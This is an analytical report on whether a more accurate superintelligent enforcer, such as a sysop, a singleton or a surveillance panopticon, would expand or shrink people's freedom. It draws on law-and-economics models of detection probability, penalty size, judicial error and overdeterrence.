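# Would a More Accurate Superintelligent Enforcer Leave People More Freedom or Less?

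## The question and the ideas it rests on

A limited superintelligent enforcer is a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than any human, that would detect and stop a short list of catastrophic acts and otherwise leave people alone. Writers on the future of AI have proposed versions of it since at least 2001, mostly as a way to survive technologies that would let a small group, or one person, do enormous damage. The proposals differ on how the system would gain power and how long it would keep it. In the more modest versions, people who weren't planning to kill anyone would hardly notice it.

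An enforcer detects violations of a rule and punishes or prevents them. Enforcers such as tax offices and traffic police also change the behavior of many people they never act against. A driver stays five miles an hour under the limit in case the speed camera is badly calibrated, and a shopkeeper skips a lawful deduction because an auditor might misread it. These people would have less to fear from an enforcer that almost never erred, so a superintelligent one might be easier to live under than today's police. But it would also catch the many drivers who now speed every day without being punished, and people could no longer rely on their violations going unnoticed. The question is which effect is larger, and whether lawmakers could compensate for the second by loosening the rules.

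### The proposed enforcers

The oldest of the proposals is the "sysop scenario", named after the system operator of a computer network. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, set it out in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The sysop is a benevolent superintelligence that serves as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. It does what people ask unless the request breaks one of a few rules of citizenship. It would refuse to kill someone, to give one person more than a fair share of the solar system's resources, or to move a person's mind into a computer against their will.

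Yudkowsky had two reasons for wanting one such system rather than many. First, if each community ran on its own AI, sooner or later one of those AIs would attack and conquer everyone who lacked a superintelligence's defences. He compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. Second, defences good enough to keep out every aggressor would also keep out rescuers, so the rulers of a closed community could create minds and torture them for ever.

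The sysop watches for aggression and for the creation and abuse of minds. Yudkowsky expects it to keep a presence even on an Earth set aside for people who want no advanced technology, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there", partly to make sure that nobody uses a home computer to build an AI that can suffer. In a footnote he imagines someone who can't stand interference and who could use his own share of matter however he liked. The sysop would stay out of sight unless he tried to make a laser and point it at a neighbour's home, in which case he would get an error message instead of a laser. Yudkowsky concedes that the picture is childish and uses it only to make the point that a power able to do anything need not interfere.

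In a March 2001 mailing-list thread titled "Sysop vs. Liberty", Yudkowsky described the sysop as a prediction rather than a requirement, and said a friendly superintelligence would abandon it if it proved unnecessary. According to *Creating Friendly AI*, one finding that would count against a sysop is that the frustration of people who simply hate sysops outweighs that of the victims it would save.

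The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, supplied the more general concept. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom writes that the machine might be "virtually undetectable" in daily life, subtly enforcing background conditions such as security. He leaves open what else those conditions would include. He thinks it a mistake to assume that every singleton would micromanage and expand its powers as large bureaucracies do, though some might. His main worry is that a singleton might go bad. Because it has no neighbours, it would lack the checks that exist on a badly run state: people can leave, other states can invade, and reformers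 inside it can use happier neighbours as a model.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an enforcer with a much broader role. His nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its goals, and it would hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, by which time humanity might know how to create a superintelligence safely. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a nanny that holds back such a superintelligence permanently.

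But Goertzel's nanny would have a broad job, since it would also have to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Its main restraint is a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. This protects majorities, but it doesn't list what the nanny must leave alone, so an unpopular minority couldn't tell from it what they would still be free to do. Goertzel calls the idea odious and defends it as he would defend government, as unpleasant but better than the alternatives. *Nanny AI*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, records Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making a superintelligence safe, so a nanny may gain little time.

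The most concrete proposal does not require a superintelligence. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers the possibility that continued invention will at some point make the means of mass destruction easy to obtain. Bostrom finds it plausible that if almost anyone could destroy a city with ordinary materials, more than one person in a million would do it whatever the consequences, which comes to several thousand people worldwide. Threats would not stop them, even if capture were certain. States would have to intercept them while they were still preparing, which would require watching everyone.

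Bostrom sketches a version of this called the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software interprets the feed in real time. He estimates that it would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than one per cent of world income. The hypothesis supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority very strongly condemns. But the same cameras could be used against other acts, and Bostrom observes that the system might pay for itself through ordinary policing, since it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime.

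Some people take such an enforcer seriously without wanting it switched on. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) ask for "conditional stabilization", meaning that a singleton or intensive global surveillance should be available if catastrophe would otherwise follow. They also warn that automated surveillance could help a regime survive without broad support and control its citizens' behaviour in finer detail.

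All these enforcers watch widely, though the modest versions intervene narrowly. To stop the one laser aimed at a house, the sysop has to know about everything that might become a laser. A person could therefore still think about the enforcer even if it never intervened in their life.

### The shadow, and four things called accuracy

An enforcer's shadow is the set of changes in people's conduct that it causes without acting. Some of these changes are intended, as when a would-be bomber gives up in advance. Others are troubling, because people also give up permitted conduct out of fear. Under an enforcer against engineered plagues, a biologist might drop a lawful vaccine project because its early steps resemble weapons work. The vaccine would be lost even though no one had punished or even contacted her. Economists call such losses overdeterrence.

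Whether a better enforcer would leave people more freedom depends on what it is better at. People use "accuracy" to mean at least four abilities. Bostrom's panopticon relies on three of them, and a cruder measure he mentions alongside it relies on the fourth.

One is noticing violations. In the panopticon, the wearable device and the software that flags suspicious activity do this. The usual measure is the detection probability *p*, the chance that the enforcer notices a violation.

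After detecting an act, the enforcer must separately judge whether it is a violation. It can err by treating permitted conduct as a violation (a mistaken conviction) or a violation as permitted (a mistaken acquittal). In the panopticon, a human officer reviews the flagged feeds. If the officers were careless, the system could have a *p* close to 1 and still misjudge many of the acts it detected. Bostrom asks whether preparations for mass destruction would be distinguishable from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit.

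An enforcer can also tell people the verdict before they act. The officer can speak to the wearer over an audio link and ask for an explanation, and may order an arrest if the wearer refuses repeated warnings to stop. The error message in Yudkowsky's footnote gives warning more cleanly, because the man with the laser learns where the limit is when he reaches it and loses only the laser. Advance notice matters because people act on the verdict they expect. If a judge were flawless but nobody could predict the rulings, people would still have to guess, and cautious people would keep a buffer, meaning a safe distance from the legal limit.

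Finally, prediction concerns acts that nobody has committed yet. As an alternative to universal monitoring, Bostrom mentions a policy of locking up anyone who, according to some set of unreliable indicators, has a more than one per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. If every prisoner were exactly at that threshold, 99 out of 100 would be innocent. He thinks the public would probably support a policy with roughly that ratio after a few great cities had been destroyed.

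Prediction of this sort differs from prevention, which means making a violation impossible or stopping it beforehand. Blocking the laser is prevention, but it only requires recognizing an act already under way. Imprisoning a suspect requires a forecast about a person who has done nothing. Anyone can comply with a rule against lasers by not building one, but to avoid being flagged by a forecast, people would have to avoid resembling those it flags, in their reading, travel, friendships or whatever else the indicators include.

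### Counting room

To compare enforcers, we need a measure of what they leave people able to do. In this report, a person's "room" is the number of options they can take without punishment or obstruction. It is the sum of the permitted options they dare to use and the forbidden options they can use safely, which we call tolerated violations.

Suppose a society's rules permit 100 options and forbid 40. Because enforcement is patchy and error-prone, people avoid 15 of the permitted options for fear of a mistaken conviction, and 25 of the forbidden ones go unpunished. Room is then 85 + 25 = 110, which is more than the 100 options the rules permit.

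If a perfectly accurate enforcer takes over under the same rules, and everybody knows it is perfectly accurate, people no longer need to avoid permitted options and can't get away with forbidden ones. Room falls to 100. If the lawmakers respond by legalising 15 of the 25 options that people used to get away with, room rises to 115.

| Invented case | Permitted options people dare to use | Forbidden options people can use safely | Room |
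|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy enforcement with mistakes | 85 | 25 | 110 |
| Perfect accuracy, same rules | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Perfect accuracy, 15 tolerated options legalised | 115 | 0 | 115 |

Let *a* be the number of permitted options people avoid and *t* the number of tolerated violations. Perfect accuracy under unchanged rules changes room by *a* − *t*, here 15 − 25 = −10. Room grows only if needless caution was keeping people from more options than lax enforcement was allowing. Legalising more than *t* − *a* of the tolerated options, here more than 10, turns the loss into a gain.

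The abilities called accuracy affect different parts of the sum. If the enforcer gets better only at noticing, the 25 tolerated violations disappear while the fear of mistakes stays, and room drops to 85. It could drop further, since an enforcer that looks at more acts has more chances to misjudge them. If judging and advance notice become perfect while noticing stays patchy, room rises to 100 + 25 = 125, the highest figure in the example. Whether a more accurate enforcer leaves people more freedom therefore depends on which ability has improved.

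The count is crude because it weighs all options equally, although the freedom to publish a pamphlet may matter more to someone than a dozen ways of parking. It also measures what people can do, not whether they should do it, so more room is not always better. The 25 tolerated violations might include smoking cannabis at home, but they might also include beating a child at home, which leaves the child less room.

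A truly narrow enforcer would also leave most of *t* untouched, because few people get away with acts like destroying cities now, and hardly anyone would miss the option. Tolerated violations come under threat if the list grows or if ordinary police gain access to the enforcer's surveillance. But even a short list casts a shadow over permitted conduct that resembles something on it.

### Two answers, and what could decide between them

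One answer is that a more accurate enforcer leaves people more freedom. Scholars of law and economics have long held that a state that catches few offenders needs harsh penalties to deter crime, so a state that catches nearly all of them can use mild ones. If it also seldom convicts people by mistake, they have less reason to keep a buffer between what they do and what the law forbids. Bostrom writes that better social control could reduce crime and the need for severe punishment, and could create a climate of trust in which new forms of social and economic life develop.

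The rival answer is that more accurate enforcement would leave people less freedom. Lawmakers write many rules more strictly than they expect anyone to apply them, and some legal scholars argue that complete enforcement, in which nearly every violation is detected and acted on, would make a tolerable body of law intolerable. On this view, much real freedom has existed in the grey zone, the conduct near or just over the limit whose treatment is uncertain. Bostrom also takes this side seriously. Universal surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life, and people who believed they were permanently on the record might grow guarded and conventional. They would partly fear public outrage or a ruined career, and a judge who never errs would not protect them from either. Bostrom does not say which side outweighs the other.

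The answers are arithmetically compatible, because the optimists are mostly talking about *a* and the critics about *t*, and both could be right about their own term. People still disagree about how large each term is, how far better accuracy would shrink the shadow, and whether lawmakers would legalise what they had only been tolerating.

Nobody can observe a superintelligent enforcer, so all the evidence is indirect, and different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the sum. Economists can use formal models to work out whether caution and penalties should rise or fall as detection or judgment improves, given assumptions about how people choose, but the models can't show how large *a* or *t* is in any real society. Experimenters can test the assumptions by varying certainty, error and punishment one at a time, though usually for small stakes and over an hour or so. In places where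 a rule came under almost complete enforcement, the stakes are real and observers can follow events for years, including whether the authorities later relaxed the rule, but other things changed in those places too.

Measured error rates show how far existing AI systems are from the near-perfect accuracy assumed here, but they don't limit how accurate a superintelligence could be. Working prototypes can show whether a monitor can report violations without revealing anything else, which matters most for the part of the shadow that comes from being on the record. Lawyers can say what happens to a body of law when its gaps close, and who would have the power to reopen them. Philosophers have to address whether an option really counts as open to someone when a far stronger power could close it at any moment and has merely chosen not to.

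## Economic models of detection and the size of penalties

The argument that punishment can be mild if it is certain dates from the eighteenth century. The Italian reformer Beccaria held in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that people fear a small punishment they are certain to suffer more than a severe one they hope to escape. He thought a penalty was large enough if offenders expected to lose more than they would gain from the crime, and he called any further severity "superfluous, and therefore tyrannical". He also thought that harsh penalties lead offenders to commit further crimes to escape punishment for the first.

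The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in *The Rationale of Punishment* that a penalty must be larger when the offender is less likely to be punished. In his example, a crime yields £10 and the offender has an even chance of escaping. A £10 penalty then deters only as much as a certain loss of £5, so the legislator has to raise it to £20. If punishment were certain, he wrote, taking back the £10 would be enough, because nobody would go to the trouble of committing a crime only to lose the proceeds and be ashamed.

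Later economists based the penalty on the harm an act does rather than the offender's gain. One reason is that some violations are worth committing. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of someone who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness. If this does $1,000 of harm to the owner, most people would want a starving hiker to eat and then pay for the damage, but they wouldn't want the same of a hiker who only wanted a free meal. The other reason is that courts can misjudge the gain. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, imagines an act that brings the offender $1,000 and does $1,000,000 of harm. If a court takes away the gain but estimates it at $950, the offender keeps $50 and still has a reason to commit the act. A penalty based on the harm leaves a much larger margin for error.

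Call the violator's gain *g*, the harm *h*, the fine *f*, and the chance that the state detects the act and collects the fine *p*. On average a violator pays *pf*, the expected fine. People who care only about averages, whom economists call risk neutral, will violate the rule if *g* > *pf*. The state wants them to violate it only if *g* > *h*. These two conditions coincide when *pf* = *h*, so the right fine is

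*f* = *h*/*p*.

For an act that does $1,000 of harm, the fine depends on detection as follows:

| Chance of detection | Fine | Violators fined, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $50,000 | 2 |
| 0.5 | $2,000 | 50 |
| 0.99 | about $1,010 | 99 |

In every row, the 100 violators together pay $100,000, which equals the harm they caused. Surer detection doesn't make violations cheaper on average. It divides the same total among nearly all the violators, instead of imposing ruinous fines on two of them and none on the other 98.

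Smaller fines are also easier to scale to the harm done. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. At a detection probability of *p* = 0.02, an act that does $10,000 of harm calls for a fine of $500,000. Most people can't pay that much, and once a fine exceeds what someone can pay, doing more harm doesn't increase the penalty. At *p* = 0.99 the fine is about $10,100, so a violator still has a reason not to do more harm.

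### Becker's case for catching few people

All three rows deter risk-neutral people equally, so the state can choose between them on cost. From this, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 paper that revived the subject, reached nearly the opposite of Beccaria's advice. A city that catches half its violators could dismiss most of its inspectors, let *p* fall to 0.02 and raise the fine from $2,000 to $50,000. Nobody would behave differently, and taxpayers would save the inspectors' salaries. By the same reasoning, the city should keep lowering *p* and raising the fine until it catches almost nobody and the fine is enormous. Polinsky and Shavell add that nobody can pay more than they own, so the best fine in this version of the model takes a violator's entire wealth.

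In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, English-speaking countries punished convicts severely but caught few offenders. Becker thought this might be because more policemen and judges visibly cost money, whereas a harsher sentence seemed to cost the public nothing.

The argument works only because detection is expensive. Becker considered the case in which catching and convicting offenders costs nothing. The state could then set *p* to one, and the fine would equal the harm done by the last offence worth allowing. He also argued that smaller improvements, such as fingerprinting and computers, lower the best penalty but may or may not raise the best chance of detection. He wrote that this may be why punishments became milder as police methods improved.

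Free detection makes mild fines possible, but if people care only about averages, it gives a state no reason to prefer the $1,010 fine to the $50,000 one. Many people, however, are risk averse, meaning that they would pay to avoid a gamble, and this favours the smaller fine.

Suppose the hiker has $60,000 and logarithmic utility, which economists often assume and which means that each extra dollar matters less to him the more he has. A 2 per cent chance of losing $50,000 is then as bad for him as a certain loss of about $2,110. He would leave the food alone even if it were worth $1,500 to him and taking it would do only $1,000 of harm. A 99 per cent chance of a $1,010 fine is as bad as a certain loss of about $1,000, so he would rightly take it. A state that could not raise *p* above 0.02 could lower the fine to allow for his caution, but any hiker it caught would still suffer a large and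 arbitrary loss.

Polinsky and Shavell find that, for risk-averse people, if raising the chance of detection costs nothing, the best policy is to detect every offense and set the fine equal to the harm. If detection costs something but is cheap enough, the best fine for these people is still below the maximum, as long as they aren't too poor.

Becker cites early estimates for seven American felonies in which the likelihood of conviction usually affected crime more than the length of the sentence. In his framework, this means that offenders were, on balance, attracted to risk, though they may have ignored distant prison years for some other reason. Rare, heavy penalties deter risk-seekers too little and the hiker too much, and both problems are reasons to favour surer detection.

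### What free detection takes away

The same model also supports the critics of complete enforcement. Stigler writes that the one decisive reason a society must forgo complete enforcement is that it costs too much. He notes that a state with enough police could identify almost every speeding car. Much of the leeway people have to break rules exists because nobody wanted to pay to remove it.

To see how much slack a sensible state would leave, suppose 10,000 risk-neutral people each have a chance to commit an act that does $1,000 of harm. Their gains from the act are spread evenly between zero and $2,000, so each one-dollar range contains five people. Each person owns $50,000, and the fine is the full $50,000.

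1. At *p* = 0.02 the expected fine is $1,000. The 5,000 people who would gain less than that refrain, and the other 5,000 go ahead. This is the ideal result if inspectors cost nothing.

2. The state now trims *p* to 0.0198, and the expected fine falls to $990. Fifty more people go ahead, with gains between $990 and $1,000. Each causes a net loss of at most $10, so together they cost society about $250. If the state saves more than $250 on inspectors, it should make the cut.

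3. Further cuts do more damage. At *p* = 0.015 the expected fine is $750, and the next person to go ahead gains $750 by doing $1,000 of harm, a net loss of $250. Lowering *p* by another thousandth would bring in about 250 such people and cost society roughly $62,500.

4. The state should stop where the savings no longer cover the loss. If a thousandth of *p* costs $62,500 in inspectors, the best *p* is 0.015. That leaves 1,250 people, those with gains between $750 and $1,000, committing acts that do more harm than good because stopping them would cost even more.

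Economists call this optimal underdeterrence. Polinsky and Shavell's general condition can be rearranged as

*h* − *pw* = *c*′(*p*) / (*wz*),

where *w* is the fine (everything the violator owns), *c*′(*p*) is the cost of raising the chance of detection a little, and *z* is the number of people per dollar of gain at the margin. The left side is the slack, $250 in the example. The cost of detection is in the numerator on the right, so if inspectors become ten times cheaper the slack shrinks to $25 and covers 125 people. If detection is free, the slack is zero.

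Suppose the state gets a free and perfect detector and lowers the fine to $1,000. The 1,250 people with gains below $1,000 stop. The 5,000 with gains above $1,000 carry on, but now they all pay the fine. Before, each had a 98.5 per cent chance of paying nothing. The number of unpunished violations falls from about 6,160 to none. Those who carry on pay $1,000 each instead of an average of $750, so as a group they are worse off under the lower fine.

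In the model this is an improvement, because the victims gain more than the violators lose. This holds only if *h* is the true harm. If the legislature puts the harm at $1,000 and it is really $600, the old expected fine of $750 was closer to the true harm than the new fine of $1,000. Sloppy enforcement partly offset the legislature's mistake, which a perfect enforcer would apply in full. Critics who defend the grey zone mostly think that lawmakers overstate harms, and we can't use the model to check whether they are right.

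The cost of enforcement can also protect people whose conduct nobody defends. *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Kaplow, 1989) studies acts such as tax evasion, where the harm is always at least as great as the benefit. Even for these acts, deterring everyone may cost more than it is worth.

Expensive enforcement also makes the written rules more lenient. Many laws punish an act only if it was unjustified, which in the model means that the gain fell below some threshold. In the example the ideal threshold is $1,000, but enforcing it requires an expected fine of $1,000. Polinsky and Shavell show that lawmakers should set a lower threshold to save on inspectors. With a threshold of $750, the law would formally excuse someone who gained $800. If enforcement became free, the best threshold would rise to $1,000 and that person would lose the excuse. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in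 *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, similarly find that when the authorities monitor a range of acts at the same rate, some very minor ones should be legal. If those acts are exempt because pursuing them is expensive, free enforcement would end their exemption too.

Lawmakers might not legalise tolerated violations just because an enforcer started catching them all. If they already believed that their rules reflected harm correctly, they would have no reason to loosen them and some reason to tighten them. To loosen them, they would first need to learn that the rules had been too strict.

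### Whether the enforcer would lower its penalties

The case for mild penalties so far depends on people like the hiker, who have good reason to break a rule and who suffer from the risk of a large fine. If nobody should break a rule and everybody obeys it, nobody pays the fine, so its size, whether $1,000 or $1,000,000, makes no difference within the model. Polinsky and Shavell note that when a state punishes every unjustified act and no justified ones, any fine at least as large as the harm gives the ideal result.

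Two of Kaplow's numerical examples show how cheaper enforcement can lead to harsher penalties. Everyone in them is risk averse and has wealth of 12, and the act does harm of 1. Nine people in ten gain 0.1 from the act, and the tenth gains 1, as much as the harm. When enforcement is expensive, the best policy is to catch 0.6 per cent of violators and fine them 9.84, which does not deter the tenth person. When enforcement is several hundred thousand times cheaper, the best policy is to catch about 4 per cent and fine them 13, which is all they have including the proceeds. Nobody then violates the rule, not even the people whose violations would do no net harm. Detection costs something in both examples. If it were free, a small fine would work just as well, but the state would have no reason to prefer it.

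An enforcer that prohibits only a short list of catastrophic acts is in much the same position, because its designers want nobody to commit them. The main reason to keep the penalties moderate would be the chance of punishing someone by mistake.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, September 2026) includes such mistakes in its model, where the choice of penalty depends on who makes it. The model covers institutions such as a lender whose applicants can fake some of what they report. The lender checks claims and catches a fake with probability *p*. An applicant caught faking ends up worse off than an accepted one by Δ, which includes any penalty. If faking is worth *D* more than the applicant's best honest alternative, it stops being worthwhile when *p*Δ reaches *D*. As in Becker's model, deterrence depends on the probability of being caught multiplied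 by the resulting loss, so the lender can use many checks and a light penalty or few checks and a heavy one. But checks also flag some honest applicants, who then receive the penalty.

Among the combinations that just deter faking, the lender's payoff is

1 − (*qα* + *c*)*D*/Δ,

where *q* is the share of applicants who are honest, *αp* is the chance that a given honest applicant gets flagged, and *c* is the cost of checking. A heavier penalty allows fewer checks, which saves money and loses fewer good customers. So the lender chooses the heaviest penalty the law allows and as little detection as possible. Social welfare also includes the suffering of the wrongly accused, which the authors assume grows faster than the penalty does. If the suffering is *κ*Δ²/2 per person, the best penalty for society is

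Δ\* = √(2(*qα* + *c*)/(*κqα*)).

With the values from one of the paper's simulations (*q* = 0.5, *α* = 0.16, *c* = 0.12, *κ* = 0.22, *D* = 0.85, and a maximum penalty of 8), society does best with a penalty of about 4.8 and an 18 per cent chance of detection. The lender prefers a penalty of 8 and a chance of about 11 per cent. Because the parameters are invented, only the direction of the gap is meaningful.

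If checking becomes free, the best penalty for society falls to about 3.0, which is Beccaria's result. The lender's best penalty stays at 8, since every check still loses it some good applicants. If checking costs what it did before but the lender wrongly flags only a tenth as many honest people, the best penalty for society rises to the legal maximum, because a heavy penalty then hurts few innocent people and saves money on checking. Cheaper detection and more accurate judgment can therefore push penalties in opposite directions.

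It is unclear whether the people in charge of a superintelligent enforcer would behave more like the lender or the social planner. A government that fines its own voters has some reason to care about the wrongly accused, but perhaps not much if they are few and unpopular. Bentham thought legislators naturally tend to be too severe, because they feel little compassion for people whom others describe as dangerous and vile. Free detection would remove the budget pressure that Becker blamed for harsh sentences, but legislators could keep the old sentences without spending anything.

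The outlook is better for minor offences. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, consider monitoring that detects many kinds of offence at once, as when a roadside police officer sees both speeding and littering. All the offences then have the same probability of detection, *p*, so the best fine for each is its harm divided by that probability, *h*/*p*, and only the gravest call for the maximum fine. If Bostrom's panopticon detected nearly everything, the right fine for litter that did $20 of harm would be about $20, so people could no longer litter for free, but a single lapse wouldn't cost them much.

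Even this result can fail when people can avoid the regulated activity altogether. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* models firms that can comply with the rules, break them or stay out of the business, and a regulator that also rewards good compliance records. The chance and the size of a penalty may then be complements, meaning that surer detection goes with heavier penalties.

### Where the formula breaks down

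The formula *f* = *h*/*p* works only if violators can pay the fine. Even when detection is certain, the fine equals the harm *h*, which for catastrophic acts is far more than anyone owns. If an engineered plague killed a million people and we valued each life at only $1 million, the fine would be a trillion dollars. When violators can't pay the full fine, Polinsky and Shavell propose adding prison, but prison terms also have a maximum.

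Another remedy is to punish dangerous acts before they do harm. In Shavell's example, an act has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1,000 of harm, so the right penalty is $100 whether or not the harm occurs. By the same arithmetic, a careless laboratory procedure with a one-in-a-million chance of releasing the trillion-dollar plague would carry a fine of $1 million, which a large institution could pay. But the enforcer would then have to watch for careless procedures instead of plagues, and so watch many more people, most of them doing lawful work.

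For the people in Bostrom's argument who want to destroy cities, *g* is effectively infinite. No fine would deter them, so the theory of penalties is of little use in working out how to stop them.

Stigler objects to counting *g* as a benefit at all. He asks what evidence there is that society values the pleasure someone gets from murder, rape or arson. Polinsky and Shavell accept that excluding such gains would justify more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence, and hence higher penalties and more detection. Stigler is surely right about the acts on a catastrophe list, and the only reason to tolerate the slack in the earlier example would be the cost of removing it. His objection is much weaker for the hiker, or for a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital.

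Some real penalties also don't work like amounts of money. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (2026) examines a reform of speeding penalties where cameras catch drivers and a car's owner can shift the blame by naming someone else as the driver. Reoffending fell sharply in the speed bands where both fines and demerit points went up. It didn't change where only fines went up, although under the formula a higher fine at the same *p* should deter some people. If the higher fines added no deterrence there, lower ones might have deterred almost as well, but the reform didn't test that.

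Violators may adapt as well. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* models a firm that can redesign its harmful conduct after being caught, so that the regulator has to detect the new version from scratch. Penalties in the model are capped. Below a certain level of investment, better monitoring can simply lead to more detections and more redesigns. Above that level the firm stops redesigning, but it still does harm until the regulator recognises what it is doing. A moderately better enforcer could therefore bring more surveillance without the milder penalties or the reduction in harm.

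An enforcer that blocks acts outright needs no fines, and in that sense it is the mildest kind, but it removes the choice to break a rule and pay the fine. A starving hiker who is sure to be fined $1,000 can still break into the cabin, eat and pay. If the enforcer keeps the door locked, the hiker goes hungry unless the enforcer can recognize when to make an exception.

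## Economic models of error and needless caution

The fine *f* = *h*/*p* is right only if the enforcer correctly judges every act it detects. Real enforcers make mistakes, and economists have worked out how those mistakes change both the right fine and the behavior of people who have broken no rule.

### The two errors

Polinsky and Shavell give the example of police who stop drivers at random and test their blood for alcohol. A drunk driver who is stopped has a chance *A* of being acquitted because the test reads too low, and a sober driver who is stopped has a chance *C* of being convicted because it reads too high.

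A driver who drinks expects to pay *p*(1 − *A*)*f* on average, and a driver who stays sober expects to pay *pCf*. Only the difference between these sums gives anyone a reason to stay sober, so a person violates the rule if

*g* > (1 − *A* − *C*)*pf*.

Mistaken acquittals and mistaken convictions therefore both weaken deterrence. Mistaken convictions do so because staying sober saves a driver less money if the police also fine sober drivers. If a test convicted drunk and sober drivers at the same rate, the fine would give nobody a reason to stay sober.

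To make up for the errors, the state has to raise the fine, *f*, to *h*/[(1 − *A* − *C*)*p*]. Suppose the harm is $1,000. An enforcer that detects a tenth of violations, acquits 20 per cent of detected violators and convicts 5 per cent of the innocent people it checks needs a fine of about $13,333. An enforcer that detects 99 per cent and makes each error once in a thousand cases needs a fine of about $1,012. The expected fine for a person who obeys the rule, *pCf*, falls from about $67 to about $1.

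These two enforcers differ in both detection and judgment. The table separates the effects.

| Detection | Mistaken acquittals and convictions | Fine needed | Expected fine on permitted conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.05 | $13,333 | $67 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 and 0.05 | $1,347 | $67 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 and 0.001 | $10,020 | $1 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 and 0.001 | $1,012 | $1 |

Better detection accounts for most of the fall in the fine, but it does nothing for the average burden on people who obey. That burden works out at *hC*/(1 − *A* − *C*), which doesn't depend on *p*, because the enforcer checks more innocent people but fines each wrongly convicted person less. Only better judgment reduces it. (Risk-averse people would still gain from better detection, since a 5 per cent chance of losing $1,347 worries them less than a 0.5 per cent chance of losing $13,333.)

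This result also depends on the state lowering the fine. If detection rises to 0.99 and legislators leave the fine at $13,333, the expected fine on permitted conduct rises tenfold, to $660.

Polinsky and Shavell find that if people are risk neutral and the state chooses both *p* and *f*, errors don't change Becker's conclusion that the fine should be as large as possible. Risk aversion does change it, and errors then strengthen the case for a smaller fine, because mistaken convictions expose everyone who obeys the rule to some risk of a fine, and these people usually far outnumber those who break it.

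### Harmless acts that people give up

A sober driver can avoid the risk of a false reading by not driving. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) models this kind of caution. In the model, some people have the chance to commit a harmful act, and others have the chance to do something harmless that resembles it. The enforcer examines a fraction of all these acts and imposes a penalty when the evidence is strong enough to pass a threshold. People give up a harmless act if it is worth less to them than the penalty they expect. Lawyers call this "chilling".

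Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, lists areas of law where this probably matters. Firms may compete less aggressively for fear of antitrust suits, and doctors who fear malpractice suits may avoid high-risk patients. The number of wrongful penalties is a poor measure of the loss. Suppose 1,000 biologists could each start a lawful project, and a 10 per cent chance of wrongful punishment deters all but 50. The enforcer then wrongly punishes about five. If the chance falls to 2 per cent and 600 go ahead, it wrongly punishes about 12, even though 550 more projects go ahead. Kaplow shows that a stricter standard of proof can increase wrongful penalties in this way.

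The size of the loss also depends on how the enforcer finds its cases. When police investigate only after a harmful act, as with most murders, strong deterrence also protects innocent people, because fewer crimes lead to fewer investigations in which they could come under suspicion. Under monitoring, the enforcer examines harmless acts whether or not anyone commits a harmful one. An enforcer against engineered plagues can't wait for a plague to start looking, so lawful biologists would remain under examination even if nobody ever tried to make one.

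Kaplow also gives an argument against mild penalties. Suppose an enforcer examines everyone and convicts 84 per cent of violators and 16 per cent of innocent people. To make violators expect to pay $1,000, it needs a fine of about $1,190, and people doing something harmless then expect to pay about $190. If it instead requires stronger evidence, it might convict only 50 per cent of violators but only 2.3 per cent of the innocent. It must then raise the fine to $2,000 to keep deterrence the same, but the expected fine on harmless acts falls to $46, so fewer people give them up. When evidence is poor, the possibility of mistakes can therefore be a reason for harsh penalties, provided the enforcer also requires stronger evidence to convict.

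The argument becomes much weaker as the evidence improves. If 99.9 per cent of violators and 0.1 per cent of the innocent are convicted, the fine is $1,001 and the expected fine on harmless acts is about $1. A larger fine with a stricter standard could save each person a dollar at most, and risk-averse people might not think that worth the risk of the larger fine.

In the most optimistic case, described in Kaplow's *Information and the Aim of Adjudication* (2015), judgment is perfect and costs nothing, so fear of mistaken punishment discourages no harmless acts. Even if judgment is imperfect, making it more accurate still deters more harmful acts and discourages fewer harmless ones. Raising the standard of proof, by contrast, discourages fewer harmless acts but also deters fewer harmful ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Kaplow and Shavell's *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*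 (1992) studies a simpler case in which people choose only whether to commit a harmful act. In that case, a more accurate state can deter as many people with less punishment, which spares violators some suffering when the punishment is prison.

Lawmakers who want to protect harmless conduct from an imperfect enforcer can narrow the rule or demand stronger evidence. Kaplow prefers stronger evidence in most cases. A higher standard of proof drops only the cases with the weakest evidence, whereas a rule against plague research that exempted registered laboratories would protect many honest biologists but also a poisoner who had registered.

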